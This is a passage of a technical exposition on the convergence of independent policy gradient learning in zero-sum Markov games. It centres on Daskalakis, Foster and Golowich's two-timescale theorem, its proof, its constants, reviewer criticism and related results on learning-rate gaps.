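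With exploration, player 1 controls only a fraction $1-\varepsilon_x$ of its behaviour. It can lose at most $2\varepsilon_x/\zeta$ per visit from the rest, because $\bar{Q}$ lies between $-1/\zeta$ and $1/\zeta$. There are at most $1/\zeta$ visits, so this adds at most $2\varepsilon_x/\zeta^2$ to $G_1$, and multiplying by $C/\zeta$ gives the lemma.

In the two-state game, suppose one episode in ten starts in the second state, and player 1 is at $p = q = 0$. Its best response wins 0.82 pennies on average, so its regret is 0.82. The derivative with respect to $p$ is still zero, but the derivative with respect to $q$ is now −0.1, so $G_1 = 0.1$. The best response visits the second state 0.82 times per episode and the current policy visits it 0.1 times, a ratio of 8.2. Multiplying this ratio by $G_1$ gives exactly the regret, $8.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The lemma's cruder constants, $\zeta = 0.2$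 and $C \approx 4.8$, give a bound of about 2.4.

### The mismatch coefficient

The factor $C$ depends on the opponent's policy, which changes during learning. To cover every policy that could arise, Daskalakis and colleagues take the worst case over both players and all opponents. Write $C_1(\pi_2)$ for the factor in player 1's bound against $\pi_2$, and $C_2(\pi_1)$ for the factor in player 2's bound against $\pi_1$. The minimax mismatch coefficient is

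$$C_{\mathcal{G}} = \max\Big\{\max_{\pi_2} C_1(\pi_2),\; \max_{\pi_1} C_2(\pi_1)\Big\}.$$

If the game can start in every state, $C_{\mathcal{G}}$ is at most $1/\min_s \rho(s)$, since no share exceeds 1. With a uniform start over $S$ states, it is at most $S$.

Some earlier analyses instead assume a bound on the concentrability coefficient. This is the largest ratio of a state's share of visits to its starting probability over all pairs of policies, including pairs in which neither player responds sensibly to the other. Daskalakis and colleagues use a five-state game to show that the two assumptions are not equivalent. In state 1, the players' actions determine the next state, where player 2 pays player 1 an amount that depends only on that state. Play then returns to state 1 unless the game stops.

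| State 1 | Player 2: action 0 | Player 2: action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 0 | state 2, pays 1 | state 3, pays 2 |
| Player 1: action 1 | state 4, pays 3 | state 5, pays 4 |

The game starts in states 1, 2, 4 and 5 with probability 1/4 each. Play reaches state 3 only if player 1 chooses action 0 and player 2 chooses action 1. Player 1 always does better with action 1 and player 2 with action 0, so no best response leads to state 3, whatever the opponent does. $C_{\mathcal{G}}$ is therefore at most 4. But the concentrability coefficient is infinite, because some pair of policies visits state 3, which has starting probability zero.

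Some dependence on a mismatch coefficient is unavoidable for methods that stop at a small gradient. Agarwal and colleagues prove this with a chain of $H+2$ states. In each state between the two ends, one of four actions moves the agent forward and the others move it back, and only the last state gives a reward. Suppose the agent starts at the beginning and moves forward with probability below 1/4 everywhere. For $H = 600$ and a discount factor of 600/601, their bound puts the size of the gradient below $10^{-71}$, while the agent's value is at least 75 below the optimum of about 221. This happens even though the gradient is exact. Algorithms that explore deliberately can solve the chain with a number of samples polynomial in its length, so the difficulty comes from the method.

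The lemma also relies on direct parameterisation. Many practical systems instead use a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the derivative with respect to a softmax parameter is the action's probability times the direct derivative, measured relative to the value of the state. An action that the player almost never takes therefore produces almost no gradient, however good it is. In matching pennies, if player 2 plays heads with probability 0.9 and player 1 does so with probability 0.999, player 1's regret is about 1.6 pennies, but each of its softmax derivatives is only about 0.0016 in size.

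### The stronger Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Boris Polyak proposed a related condition in 1963 for minimizing a function $f$. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires a constant $\mu > 0$ such that

$$\tfrac12 \|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(f(x) - \min f\big)$$

for every $x$. Like gradient dominance, it allows non-convex functions and makes every stationary point a global minimum. The difference is the square. If the gradient has size 0.01, the PL condition limits the remaining error to the order of 0.0001, while gradient dominance limits it only to the order of 0.01. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, put both into one family, with gradient dominance of degree one for the weaker property and degree two for the stronger.

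The square in the PL condition gives a faster convergence guarantee. Under this condition, gradient descent shrinks the error by a constant factor per step, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. With gradient dominance of degree one, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of steps for a single agent with exact gradients grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and applies only to the best policy found during the run.

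For two players, Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, define a two-sided PL condition, which requires $f(x, y)$ to satisfy the PL inequality in $x$ for every $y$ and $-f$ to satisfy it in $y$ for every $x$. The function $x^2 - 4y^2 - (10 - 3\sin^2 x)\sin^2 y$ satisfies this condition but is neither convex in $x$ nor concave in $y$. Under the condition, they prove that alternating GDA converges linearly to equilibrium, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step.

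Daskalakis and colleagues could not use that theorem, because Markov games do not satisfy the two-sided PL condition. Even matching pennies violates it. With $f(u,v) = uv$ and $v > 0$, player 1's best response is $u = -1$ and its regret is $v(1+u)$. The improvement predicted by the gradient is also $v(1+u)$, so gradient dominance holds with constant 1. The PL condition would require $v^2/2 \ge \mu v(1+u)$, or $v \ge 2\mu(1+u)$. For any fixed $\mu$ and any $u > -1$, this fails when $v$ is small enough, meaning player 2 is close to its equilibrium policy.

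### Every player of every Markov game

The proof of the lemma does not use the zero-sum assumption. It fixes player 2's policy and considers only player 1's rewards, so it does not depend on player 2's rewards or the number of opponents. Zhang, Ren and Li (2021) make this explicit in *Gradient play in stochastic games*. When the other players' policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with rewards and transitions averaged over the others' actions. Zhang, Ren and Li call this problem the player's averaged decision process, and the single-agent lemma applies to it. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, state the same property for general Markov games with any number of players and describe it as a PL condition with linear gradient growth. Both papers use a stricter mismatch coefficient than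 $C_{\mathcal{G}}$, defined as the largest ratio over all policies, and both assume that play visits every state under any policies.

It follows that a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it is stationary for every player. If a player's gradient indicates a possible improvement (a first-order improvement), a small enough step in that direction improves the player's objective, so the policies are not an equilibrium. If no player has a first-order improvement, gradient dominance makes every player's regret zero. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends $C_{\mathcal{G}}$ to any number of players and shows that if the first-order improvements are at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $C_{\mathcal{G}}\,\varepsilon$ by deviating. This result also covers objectives that are not sums of rewards, such as visiting all states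 equally often.

The equivalence gives a short proof that a Nash equilibrium exists. When every player takes one projected gradient step at the same time, the update maps the set of joint policies continuously into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. That point is stationary, and hence a Nash equilibrium.

The employment game illustrates the equivalence in a general-sum game. If the employee works with probability $w$ and the employer inspects with probability $i$, the employee's derivative is $3i-1$ and the employer's is $1-2w$. The only stationary point is $w = 1/2$, $i = 1/3$, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

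Gradient dominance is weaker with several players than with one. For a single agent, every stationary point is a global optimum. In a cooperative game where (Up, Left) pays both players 2 and (Down, Right) pays both 1, always playing (Down, Right) is stationary because neither player gains by switching alone. Zhang, Ren and Li therefore claim only that stationary points are Nash equilibria, not that they are the best equilibria.

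Gradient dominance also does not imply that learning reaches a stationary point. In the employment game, players who take small gradient steps at equal rates circle the equilibrium, as they do in matching pennies. In a zero-sum game with a rate gap, the slow player can descend $\Phi$, and gradient dominance then ensures that a near-stationary point of $\Phi$ is a near-optimal policy. In general-sum games, each player follows the gradient of a different function, and no single function is guaranteed to improve as they all learn. For these games, Zhang, Ren and Li prove convergence only from starting points close to certain equilibria, as do Giannou and colleagues.

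## The convergence theorem of Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich

Gradient dominance makes a near-stationary point of $\Phi(x) = \max_y V(x,y)$ a near-optimal policy for player 1, but it does not show that learning reaches such a point. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it does when player 1 learns slowly, player 2 learns quickly, and each estimates its gradient from its own rewards. They first prove convergence for a general class of min-max problems, then apply the result to Markov games.

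### The algorithm

Player 1 stores a table $x$ with a probability for each of its $A$ actions in each of the $S$ states. Player 2 stores a table $y$ for its $B$ actions. Every episode has four steps:

1. Player 1 mixes its table with random exploration, $\pi_x(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,x(a \mid s) + \varepsilon_x/A$, and player 2 does the same with $y$, $\varepsilon_y$ and $B$.
2. They play one episode with these policies. Each records the states, its own actions and the rewards.
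3. Each computes its REINFORCE estimate. Whenever player 1 took action $a$ in state $s$, it adds the episode's total reward times $(1-\varepsilon_x)/\pi_x(a \mid s)$ to the entry for $(s,a)$.
4. Both take a projected gradient step at the same time, player 1 downhill with learning rate $\eta_x$ and player 2 uphill with learning rate $\eta_y$, and discard the episode.

Exploration keeps each of player 1's action probabilities at or above $\varepsilon_x/A$, which limits the variance of player 1's estimate to $24A^2/(\varepsilon_x\zeta^4)$. The players' rules differ only in their signs, learning rates and exploration probabilities.

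### The theorem and its episode bound

For a target accuracy $\varepsilon$, Daskalakis and colleagues choose the four settings below, up to constant factors. Here $A \vee B$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and $C_{\mathcal{G}}$ is the minimax mismatch coefficient.

| Setting | Dependence on ε | Remaining factors |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's learning rate $\eta_x$ | $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ | $\zeta^{44.5} / \big(C_{\mathcal{G}}^{15.5}(A\vee B)^{9.75}S^{0.75}\big)$ |
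| Player 2's learning rate $\eta_y$ | $\varepsilon^{6}$ | $\zeta^{27} / \big(C_{\mathcal{G}}^{9}(A\vee B)^{6}S^{0.5}\big)$ |
| Player 1's exploration $\varepsilon_x$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\zeta^{3} / \big(C_{\mathcal{G}}(A\vee B)^{0.5}S^{0.5}\big)$ |
| Player 2's exploration $\varepsilon_y$ | $\varepsilon^{2}$ | $\zeta^{8} / \big(C_{\mathcal{G}}^{3}(A\vee B)S^{0.5}\big)$ |

Their Theorem 1 is that player 1's policies then satisfy

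$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_{x^{(i)}},\pi_2)\right] - V^\star \le \varepsilon$$

after a number of episodes of order

$$N = O\Big(\varepsilon^{-12.5}\;\zeta^{-48.5}\;C_{\mathcal{G}}^{17.5}\;S^{1.25}\;(A\vee B)^{10.75}\Big).$$

The bound on the number of episodes is polynomial in every quantity, but enormous. With $\varepsilon = \zeta = 0.1$, the factors in $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ alone come to $10^{12.5} \times 10^{48.5} = 10^{61}$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by about 5,800, and halving $\zeta$, which doubles the longest expected game, multiplies it by about $4 \times 10^{14}$. Even for matching pennies, where $\zeta$, $S$ and $C_{\mathcal{G}}$ are all 1, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is about $5 \times 10^{15}$ episodes, ignoring the unstated constant.

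The rate ratio $\eta_x/\eta_y$ contains the factor $\varepsilon^{4.5}$, which is about 3 in 100,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It also contains $\zeta^{17.5}$, so the ratio falls below $10^{-22}$ if $\zeta$ is also 0.1. In matching pennies, a ratio of 1 to 100 already brings player 1's average error down to 0.064 when both players know their exact gradients. Noisy gradients make the problem harder, but the example suggests that much of the gap between these ratios comes from the proof. Daskalakis and colleagues write that they did not try to optimize the bound and that it "can almost certainly be improved".

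### The general min-max theorem

Theorem 1 follows from a result about any function $f(x,y)$ that player 1 lowers and player 2 raises, which Daskalakis and colleagues call Theorem 2 and state in full as Theorem 2a. It has three conditions:

- **Regularity.** Moving either variable changes $f$ by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and changes the gradient by at most $\ell$ times that distance.
- **Gradient dominance for both players.** For player 1 this means $\max_{\bar{x}:\,\|\bar{x}-x\|\le 1} \langle \nabla_x f(x,y),\, x-\bar{x}\rangle \ge \mu_x\big(f(x,y) - \min_{x'} f(x',y)\big) - \delta_x$. Player 2 has the mirror-image condition with $\mu_y$ and $\delta_y$.
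- **Unbiased gradient estimates.** Their variances are at most $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$.

For Markov games, $\ell$ is of order $(A\vee B)/\zeta^3$, $L$ is of order $\sqrt{A\vee B}/\zeta^2$, and both $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ equal $\zeta/C_{\mathcal{G}}$. The slack terms $\delta_x$ and $\delta_y$ are $2\varepsilon_x/\zeta^2$ and $2\varepsilon_y/\zeta^2$, and they result from exploration. The exponent of $\zeta$ in the episode bound comes from these constants. For example, $\ell$ enters the bound to the fifth power and so contributes 15 of the 48.5.

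The step that applies Theorem 2a to Markov games contains a small error. Theorem 2a compares $x$ only with points within distance 1, while the gradient dominance lemma for Markov games compares it with every policy, and two policies can be $\sqrt{2S}$ apart. Daskalakis and colleagues use $\mu_x = \zeta/C_{\mathcal{G}}$ without adjusting for this difference. Rescaling the longer moves would shrink $\mu_x$ by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2S}$, so the episode bound should have a higher power of $S$, though it would still be polynomial.

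### A smooth stand-in for Φ

Player 1 tries to minimize $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$, which can have kinks where player 2's best response switches. In matching pennies, $\Phi(u) = |u|$, where $u$ is player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails. The slope is 1 at both $u = 0.05$ and $u = 0.9$, so the size of the gradient does not show how close player 1 is to its optimum.

The function $\Phi$ is $\ell$-weakly convex, meaning that $\Phi(x) + \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|x\|^2$ is convex. Since the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance, $f(x,y) + \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|x\|^2$ is convex in $x$ for every fixed $y$. Taking the maximum over $y$ preserves convexity, so $\Phi(x) + \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|x\|^2$ is convex too. The argument uses no property of $f$ in $y$, so it also holds in Markov games.

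For a weakly convex function, the Moreau envelope provides a usable gradient. With the parameter that Daskalakis and colleagues use, it is

$$\widetilde{\Phi}(x) = \min_{x'} \big\{\Phi(x') + \ell\,\|x'-x\|^2\big\}.$$

The envelope is the lowest value of $\Phi$ that player 1 could reach from $x$ if it had to pay a penalty for the distance. Let $\hat{x}$ be the minimizing $x'$. The penalty outweighs the concave part of $\Phi$, so there is only one such point. The envelope is differentiable, with

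$$\nabla\widetilde{\Phi}(x) = 2\ell\,(x-\hat{x}).$$

If this gradient has size $\iota$, then $\hat{x}$ lies within $\iota/(2\ell)$ of $x$, and $\Phi$ has a subgradient of size at most $\iota$ at $\hat{x}$. (A subgradient is an ordinary gradient where $\Phi$ is smooth. At a kink, it is any slope between those on the two sides.)

In matching pennies, $\ell = 1$. The envelope is $u^2$ when $|u| \le 1/2$ and $|u| - 1/4$ otherwise. At $u = 0.05$ its slope is 0.1, which correctly indicates that the optimum is near.

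### How the slow player descends

Player 1 does not follow the gradient of $\Phi$ or of its envelope. It follows $\nabla_x f(x_t,y_t)$ against whatever player 2 is currently doing. Let

$$\Delta_t = \Phi(x_t) - f(x_t,y_t)$$

be the amount that player 2 gives up by not playing a best response. The proof bounds how much this shortfall can mislead player 1.

Because the envelope at the new point $x_{t+1}$ is a minimum over all $x'$, it is at most the value at the old $\hat{x}_t$, which is $\Phi(\hat{x}_t) + \ell\|\hat{x}_t - x_{t+1}\|^2$. Expanding the square after one gradient step shows that, apart from noise, the envelope changes by at most $2\ell\eta_x\langle \hat{x}_t - x_t, \nabla_x f(x_t,y_t)\rangle$. Smoothness bounds the inner product:

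$$\langle \hat{x}_t - x_t, \nabla_x f(x_t,y_t)\rangle \le f(\hat{x}_t,y_t) - f(x_t,y_t) + \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\hat{x}_t-x_t\|^2.$$

Here $f(\hat{x}_t,y_t)$ is at most $\Phi(\hat{x}_t)$, and $f(x_t,y_t)$ equals $\Phi(x_t) - \Delta_t$. By the definition of $\hat{x}_t$, $\Phi(\hat{x}_t)$ is at least $\ell\|\hat{x}_t-x_t\|^2$ below $\Phi(x_t)$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $\Delta_t - \tfrac{\ell}{2}\|\hat{x}_t-x_t\|^2$. Substituting $\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\| = \|\nabla\widetilde{\Phi}(x_t)\|/(2\ell)$ gives the descent inequality, Lemma 7 in the paper:

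$$\mathbb{E}\,\widetilde{\Phi}(x_{t+1}) \le \mathbb{E}\,\widetilde{\Phi}(x_t) - \frac{\eta_x}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\widetilde{\Phi}(x_t)\|^2 + 2\eta_x\ell\,\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_t + \eta_x^2\,\ell\,(L^2+\sigma_x^2).$$

The envelope falls whenever its gradient is large compared with player 2's shortfall. Because the envelope is bounded below, summing the inequality over all episodes bounds the average squared gradient by a constant times the average of $\Delta_t$, plus terms that vanish with more episodes and a smaller $\eta_x$. The proof must then show that $\Delta_t$ is small on average.

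### Why the earlier argument was not enough

The descent inequality comes from *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019), which analysed GDA with a slow player 1 for functions that are concave in $y$ and possibly nonconvex in $x$. Their theorem yields a stationary point of $\Phi$ but not necessarily a global minimum, which is NP-hard to find in general. In Markov games, gradient dominance for player 1 implies that a stationary point of $\Phi$ is a global minimum. Player 2 is harder to handle, because $V$ need not be concave in player 2's policy.

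When $f$ is strongly concave in $y$, player 2's best response moves only a little when $x$ does, and Lin and colleagues bound the distance between $y_t$ and the current best response. When $f$ is merely concave, the best response can jump. They then divide the run into blocks of episodes so short that player 1 barely moves within one, and fix a single best response $y^\star$ for the block. In the version without noise, concavity gives

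$$\Delta_t \le \frac{\|y_t-y^\star\|^2 - \|y_{t+1}-y^\star\|^2}{\eta_y},$$

up to a correction for player 1's small movements. Every step with a large shortfall brings player 2 noticeably closer to $y^\star$. Over a block, the distances cancel except at the two ends, so the total shortfall cannot be large.

Without concavity, a gradient step can move player 2 away from its best response. Suppose player 2 can quit in a first state, for a reward of 0, or continue, which leads to a second state with probability 0.8. In the second state, a good action wins 1, a bad action loses 1, and the game ends. One episode in ten starts in the second state. The best response is to continue and choose the good action. If player 2 continues with probability 0.1 and picks the good action with probability 0.25, the expected reward from continuing is negative. The derivative of player 2's expected reward is −0.36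 with respect to the probability of continuing and 0.344 with respect to the probability of the good action. A small gradient step raises player 2's reward but moves it farther from the best response, so the inequality above fails.

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) later simplified the analysis and extended it to nonsmooth functions in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, but they still assume concavity in $y$.

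### How the fast player keeps up

Daskalakis and colleagues avoid distances to a best response altogether. They track a potential, which is a smoothed version of player 2's own objective at the current $x_t$:

$$\psi_t(y) = \max_{y'}\big\{f(x_t,y') - \ell\,\|y'-y\|^2\big\}.$$

This is the Moreau envelope turned upside down, because player 2 is maximizing. Let $\Gamma_t = \|\nabla\psi_t(y_t)\|$. If $\Gamma_t$ is small, then a point $\hat{y}$ close to $y_t$ is nearly stationary for player 2. Gradient dominance makes $\hat{y}$ nearly a best response, and since $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, $y_t$ does nearly as well:

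$$\Delta_t \le \frac{1}{\mu_y}\left(\Big(\frac{L}{2\ell}+1\Big)\Gamma_t + \delta_y\right).$$

It is therefore enough to show that $\Gamma_t$ is small on average. Two effects change the potential between episodes. Player 2's gradient step raises it by about $\tfrac{\eta_y}{2}\Gamma_t^2$, less a cost for noise. Player 1's step changes the function that player 2 is climbing, but by at most $L$ times the distance player 1 moved (Lemma 8). Combining the two gives Lemma 9:

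$$\mathbb{E}\,\psi_{t+1}(y_{t+1}) \ge \mathbb{E}\,\psi_t(y_t) + \frac{\eta_y}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\Gamma_t^2 - \eta_x L\sqrt{L^2+\sigma_x^2} - \eta_y^2\,\ell\,(L^2+\sigma_y^2).$$

(The sentence that introduces this lemma in the paper describes the potential as decreasing, but the inequality shows it rising.) The potential stays within a range of size $K = (D_x+D_y)L$, where $D_x$ and $D_y$ are the largest distances between two points in each player's set. Adding the inequality over $T$ episodes and dividing by $T\eta_y/2$ gives

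$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\Gamma_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{2K}{T\eta_y} + 2L\sqrt{L^2+\sigma_x^2}\;\frac{\eta_x}{\eta_y} + 2\ell\,(L^2+\sigma_y^2)\,\eta_y.$$

The gap between the learning rates appears in the proof as the ratio $\eta_x/\eta_y$. If player 1 moves too fast, it can keep lowering the potential as quickly as player 2 raises it, and $\Gamma_t$ may never become small.

Matching pennies illustrates why the proof tracks player 2's reward instead of its policy. When $u$ passes zero, player 2's best response jumps to the other extreme, and player 2 may then be at the wrong extreme for many episodes. But its reward is at most $2|u|$ below that of a best response, and this gap is tiny as long as player 1 stays near zero. Player 1's descent depends only on the gap in reward, so it doesn't matter that player 2's policy is far from a best response.

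### From a small gradient to a near-equilibrium

The two halves of the proof together show that the envelope's gradient is small on average. To relate this to player 1's error, suppose the gradient at $x$ has size $\iota$, and let $g$ be a subgradient of $\Phi$ at the nearby point $\hat{x}$ with size at most $\iota$.

Danskin's theorem describes the subgradients of a maximum. At any point, they are the gradients $\nabla_x f(\hat{x},y)$ for all best responses $y$, together with every weighted average of these gradients. If $\Phi$ is differentiable at $\hat{x}$, there is only one subgradient, so $g = \nabla_x f(\hat{x},y)$ for any best response $y$. Gradient dominance against that $y$ then gives

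$$\mu_x\big(f(\hat{x},y) - \min_{x'}f(x',y)\big) \le \iota + \delta_x.$$

Since $y$ is a best response to $\hat{x}$, $f(\hat{x},y) = \Phi(\hat{x})$. And for a fixed $y$, player 1 can always do at least as well as it can against the worst case, so $\min_{x'}f(x',y) \le \min_{x'}\Phi(x')$. Player 1's error at $\hat{x}$ is therefore at most $(\iota+\delta_x)/\mu_x$. Moving back from $\hat{x}$ to $x$ adds at most $L\iota/(2\ell)$:

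$$\Phi(x) - \min_{x'}\Phi(x') \le \left(\frac{1}{\mu_x}+\frac{L}{2\ell}\right)\iota + \frac{\delta_x}{\mu_x}.$$

The published proof of this last step, Lemma 12, has a gap. It proves the inequality for $\hat{x}$ only where $\Phi$ is differentiable, then extends the final bound to other starting points $x$ by continuity. But $\Phi$ often has a kink at $\hat{x}$ itself. In matching pennies, $\hat{x}$ is the kink at zero whenever $|u| \le 1/2$. At a kink, $g$ may be an average of gradients against several best responses and not equal the gradient against any one of them.

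The gap can be closed for Markov games. With exploration, play reaches the same states whichever best response player 2 uses, and all best responses earn the same value from each of those states. Player 1's gradient is therefore linear in the expected number of times player 2 takes each action in each state. Randomizing between two best responses at the start of an episode averages these counts, and some single best-response policy produces the same averages. Every subgradient is therefore the gradient against some best response, so the argument above also applies at kinks.

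### Where the exponents come from

Player 1's error is proportional to the size of the envelope's gradient, so that gradient must be of order $\varepsilon$ and its square of order $\varepsilon^2$. By the descent inequality, the average of $\Delta_t$ must then also be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Since $\Delta_t$ is proportional to $\Gamma_t$, the average of $\Gamma_t^2$ must be of order $\varepsilon^4$, and this fixes both learning rates.

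| Requirement | With constant noise | With REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in player 2's gradient: $\sigma_y^2\eta_y \approx \varepsilon^4$ | $\eta_y \approx \varepsilon^4$ | $\eta_y \approx \varepsilon^6$ |
| Player 1's movement: $\sigma_x\eta_x/\eta_y \approx \varepsilon^4$ | $\eta_x \approx \varepsilon^8$ | $\eta_x \approx \varepsilon^{10.5}$ |
| Enough episodes for player 1 to descend: $T \approx 1/(\varepsilon^2\eta_x)$ | $T \approx \varepsilon^{-10}$ | $T \approx \varepsilon^{-12.5}$ |

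The REINFORCE column is worse because less exploration means more noise. Player 1's exploration adds a proportional bias to its error, so $\varepsilon_x$ can be of order $\varepsilon$. Player 2's exploration adds to $\Delta_t$, which must be of order $\varepsilon^2$, so $\varepsilon_y$ must be too. The variances grow as $1/\varepsilon_x$ and $1/\varepsilon_y$, which makes $\sigma_x$ of order $\varepsilon^{-0.5}$ and $\sigma_y^2$ of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

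### Limits and early criticism

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the slow player. In their slides on the result, *Near-Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich report that the guarantee does not hold for player 2 in their experiments. To get a good policy for both, the players can run the algorithm twice and swap roles in between. This doubles the number of episodes and requires more coordination, since the players must also agree on when to swap. Lin and colleagues propose the same remedy for functions that are convex in $x$ and concave in $y$.

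The bound is on the expected average error over the run. To get a policy whose expected error meets the bound, player 1 can draw an episode number at random beforehand and keep the policy from that episode, but the final policy's error may exceed $\varepsilon$. Because the learning rates are constants that depend on $\varepsilon$, running more episodes at the same rates does not guarantee a smaller error. Daskalakis and colleagues leave last-iterate convergence as an open problem and suggest the extragradient method as a candidate.

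The theorem also applies only to tabular games, in which each player stores a separate probability for every action in every state. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich leave extensions to softmax policies and to function approximation, where a player computes its policy from features of the state, for future work. One reviewer of their paper considered the study incomplete without function approximation.

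The reviewers objected most to the word "independent". One pointed out that requiring the players to agree on who learns slowly is unnatural when one player benefits more from the agreement. Both players have a reason to want the slow role, since the theorem gives only the slow player a safe policy. If both take the slow rate, their rates are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. Another reviewer noted that the paper recommends independent learning for settings where agents don't know who else is present, while the algorithm works only if the opponent runs the matching rule. To set its learning rate, each player also needs to know $S$, $\zeta$, $C_{\mathcal{G}}$ and the larger of its own and its opponent's numbers of actions.

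In a reply published with the NeurIPS reviews, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich argued that their approach needs no coordination if one imagines two types of agents, one of which happens to take larger steps. The meta-review recommended acceptance but asked them to tone down the independence claims. The final paper is more cautious and lists the need to coordinate the learning rates as an important caveat.

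A reviewer called the $\varepsilon^{-12.5}$ bound "unreasonably slow". Daskalakis and colleagues replied that the slowness comes from the very small $\eta_x$, and that even Lin and colleagues' bound for the concave case with noisy gradients is of order $\varepsilon^{-8}$. However, Lin and colleagues count the steps to a stationary point, whereas Daskalakis and colleagues count the episodes to a near-equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues also conceded that the running time may rule out immediate practical use and offered the theorem as a baseline.

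Faster algorithms already existed, and reviewers cited coordinated methods that explore deliberately and so need no mismatch coefficient. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a concurrent independent method, Nash V-learning, which Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu published in 2020. Its bound depends less steeply on $S$, $A$, $B$ and $\zeta$, and not at all on $C_{\mathcal{G}}$, but the policies it learns depend on more than the current state. In the abstract in the conference record, Daskalakis and colleagues claim the first finite-sample convergence result for independent learning in competitive games. In the later version of the paper, they narrow this to independent policy gradient methods, which fits better with Nash V-learning's existence.

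Daskalakis and colleagues also write, in the abstract on their paper's record page, that the two-timescale rule "is necessary". In their reply to the reviewers, they explain that this concerns players who use plain gradient updates. With equal learning rates, such players can cycle even in a matrix game, so the average error in Theorem 1 need not go to zero. The remark does not rule out equal rates for other update rules, and they expect extragradient updates to work without a rate gap. It also does not mean that the ratio has to be as small as $\varepsilon^{4.5}$, which is only what their proof requires.

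## How large the gap between learning rates must be

The proof of Daskalakis and colleagues sets player 1's learning rate below player 2's by a factor of order $\varepsilon^{4.5}$. Equal rates can fail in matching pennies, but that game is an extreme case because its payoff has no curvature. Later work on general functions $f(x,y)$ has examined whether GDA still needs different rates when the function is better behaved, and how large the gap must be.

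### Cycles under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Mourrat proves that equal rates can fail to converge even when both players satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which matching pennies violates. The condition limits a player's regret to a constant times its squared gradient. The counterexample is a smooth function on the square $[-1,1]^2$ that satisfies the PL condition in both variables and has a single stationary point, an equilibrium at the origin. From an open set of starting points, continuous-time GDA at equal rates circles the origin forever.

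Near the origin, up to a rescaling of the square, the function is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}x^2 + xy - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ with $\gamma \approx 0.25$. It curves the right way for each player, so play that starts close enough spirals in. Farther out, Mourrat bends the function so that GDA leaves the quantity

$$3x^4 + 4x^3y + 6x^2y^2 - 4xy^3 + 3y^4$$

unchanged. Its level curves are closed loops, like tilted squares with rounded corners, and play that starts on one of the outer loops stays on it.

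Making the function strongly convex for player 1 does not rule out cycles either. Mourrat replaces $f$ by $F = e^{\beta f}/\beta$, whose gradient is $e^{\beta f}\nabla f$. This multiplies both players' gradients by the same positive factor, so play follows the same cycles at a different speed. The second derivative of $F$ in $x$ is $e^{\beta f}\big(\partial_x^2 f + \beta(\partial_x f)^2\big)$. Where $\partial_x f = 0$, the PL condition makes the first term positive, and everywhere else a large $\beta$ makes the second term dominate. $F$ is then strongly convex in $x$ and PL in $y$.

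Mourrat's result does not contradict the convergence theorem of Yang, Kiyavash and He for the two-sided PL condition, because their theorem assumes that player 1 learns much more slowly than player 2. Mourrat's result applies only to continuous time, and the function it uses does not come from a Markov game.

### Near an equilibrium, a ratio of order κ

For some functions, GDA needs a gap between the learning rates to converge, even when play starts next to the solution. At a strict local min-max point, both gradients are zero, $f$ curves downward in $y$, and $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$ curves upward in $x$. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that GDA started near such a point converges to it if the ratio of player 2's rate to player 1's exceeds a finite threshold, which depends on the point. Any other non-degenerate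 stationary point repels play once the ratio is large enough.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, found how large the ratio has to be. Let $L$ bound the second derivatives of $f$ near the point, let $\mu$ be the smallest curvature in $y$, and let $\kappa = L/\mu$ be the condition number. Their hard example is

$$f(x,y) = -\tfrac{L}{2}x^2 + Lxy - \tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2.$$

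If player 2 stood still at $y = 0$, player 1 would move away from $x = 0$, because $f$ falls in both directions. Only player 2's response, $y = \kappa x$, makes moving away costly, and with that response $\Phi(x) = \tfrac{L}{2}(\kappa-1)x^2$. In continuous time, the two updates are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta_x L(x-y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \eta_y(Lx - \mu y).$$

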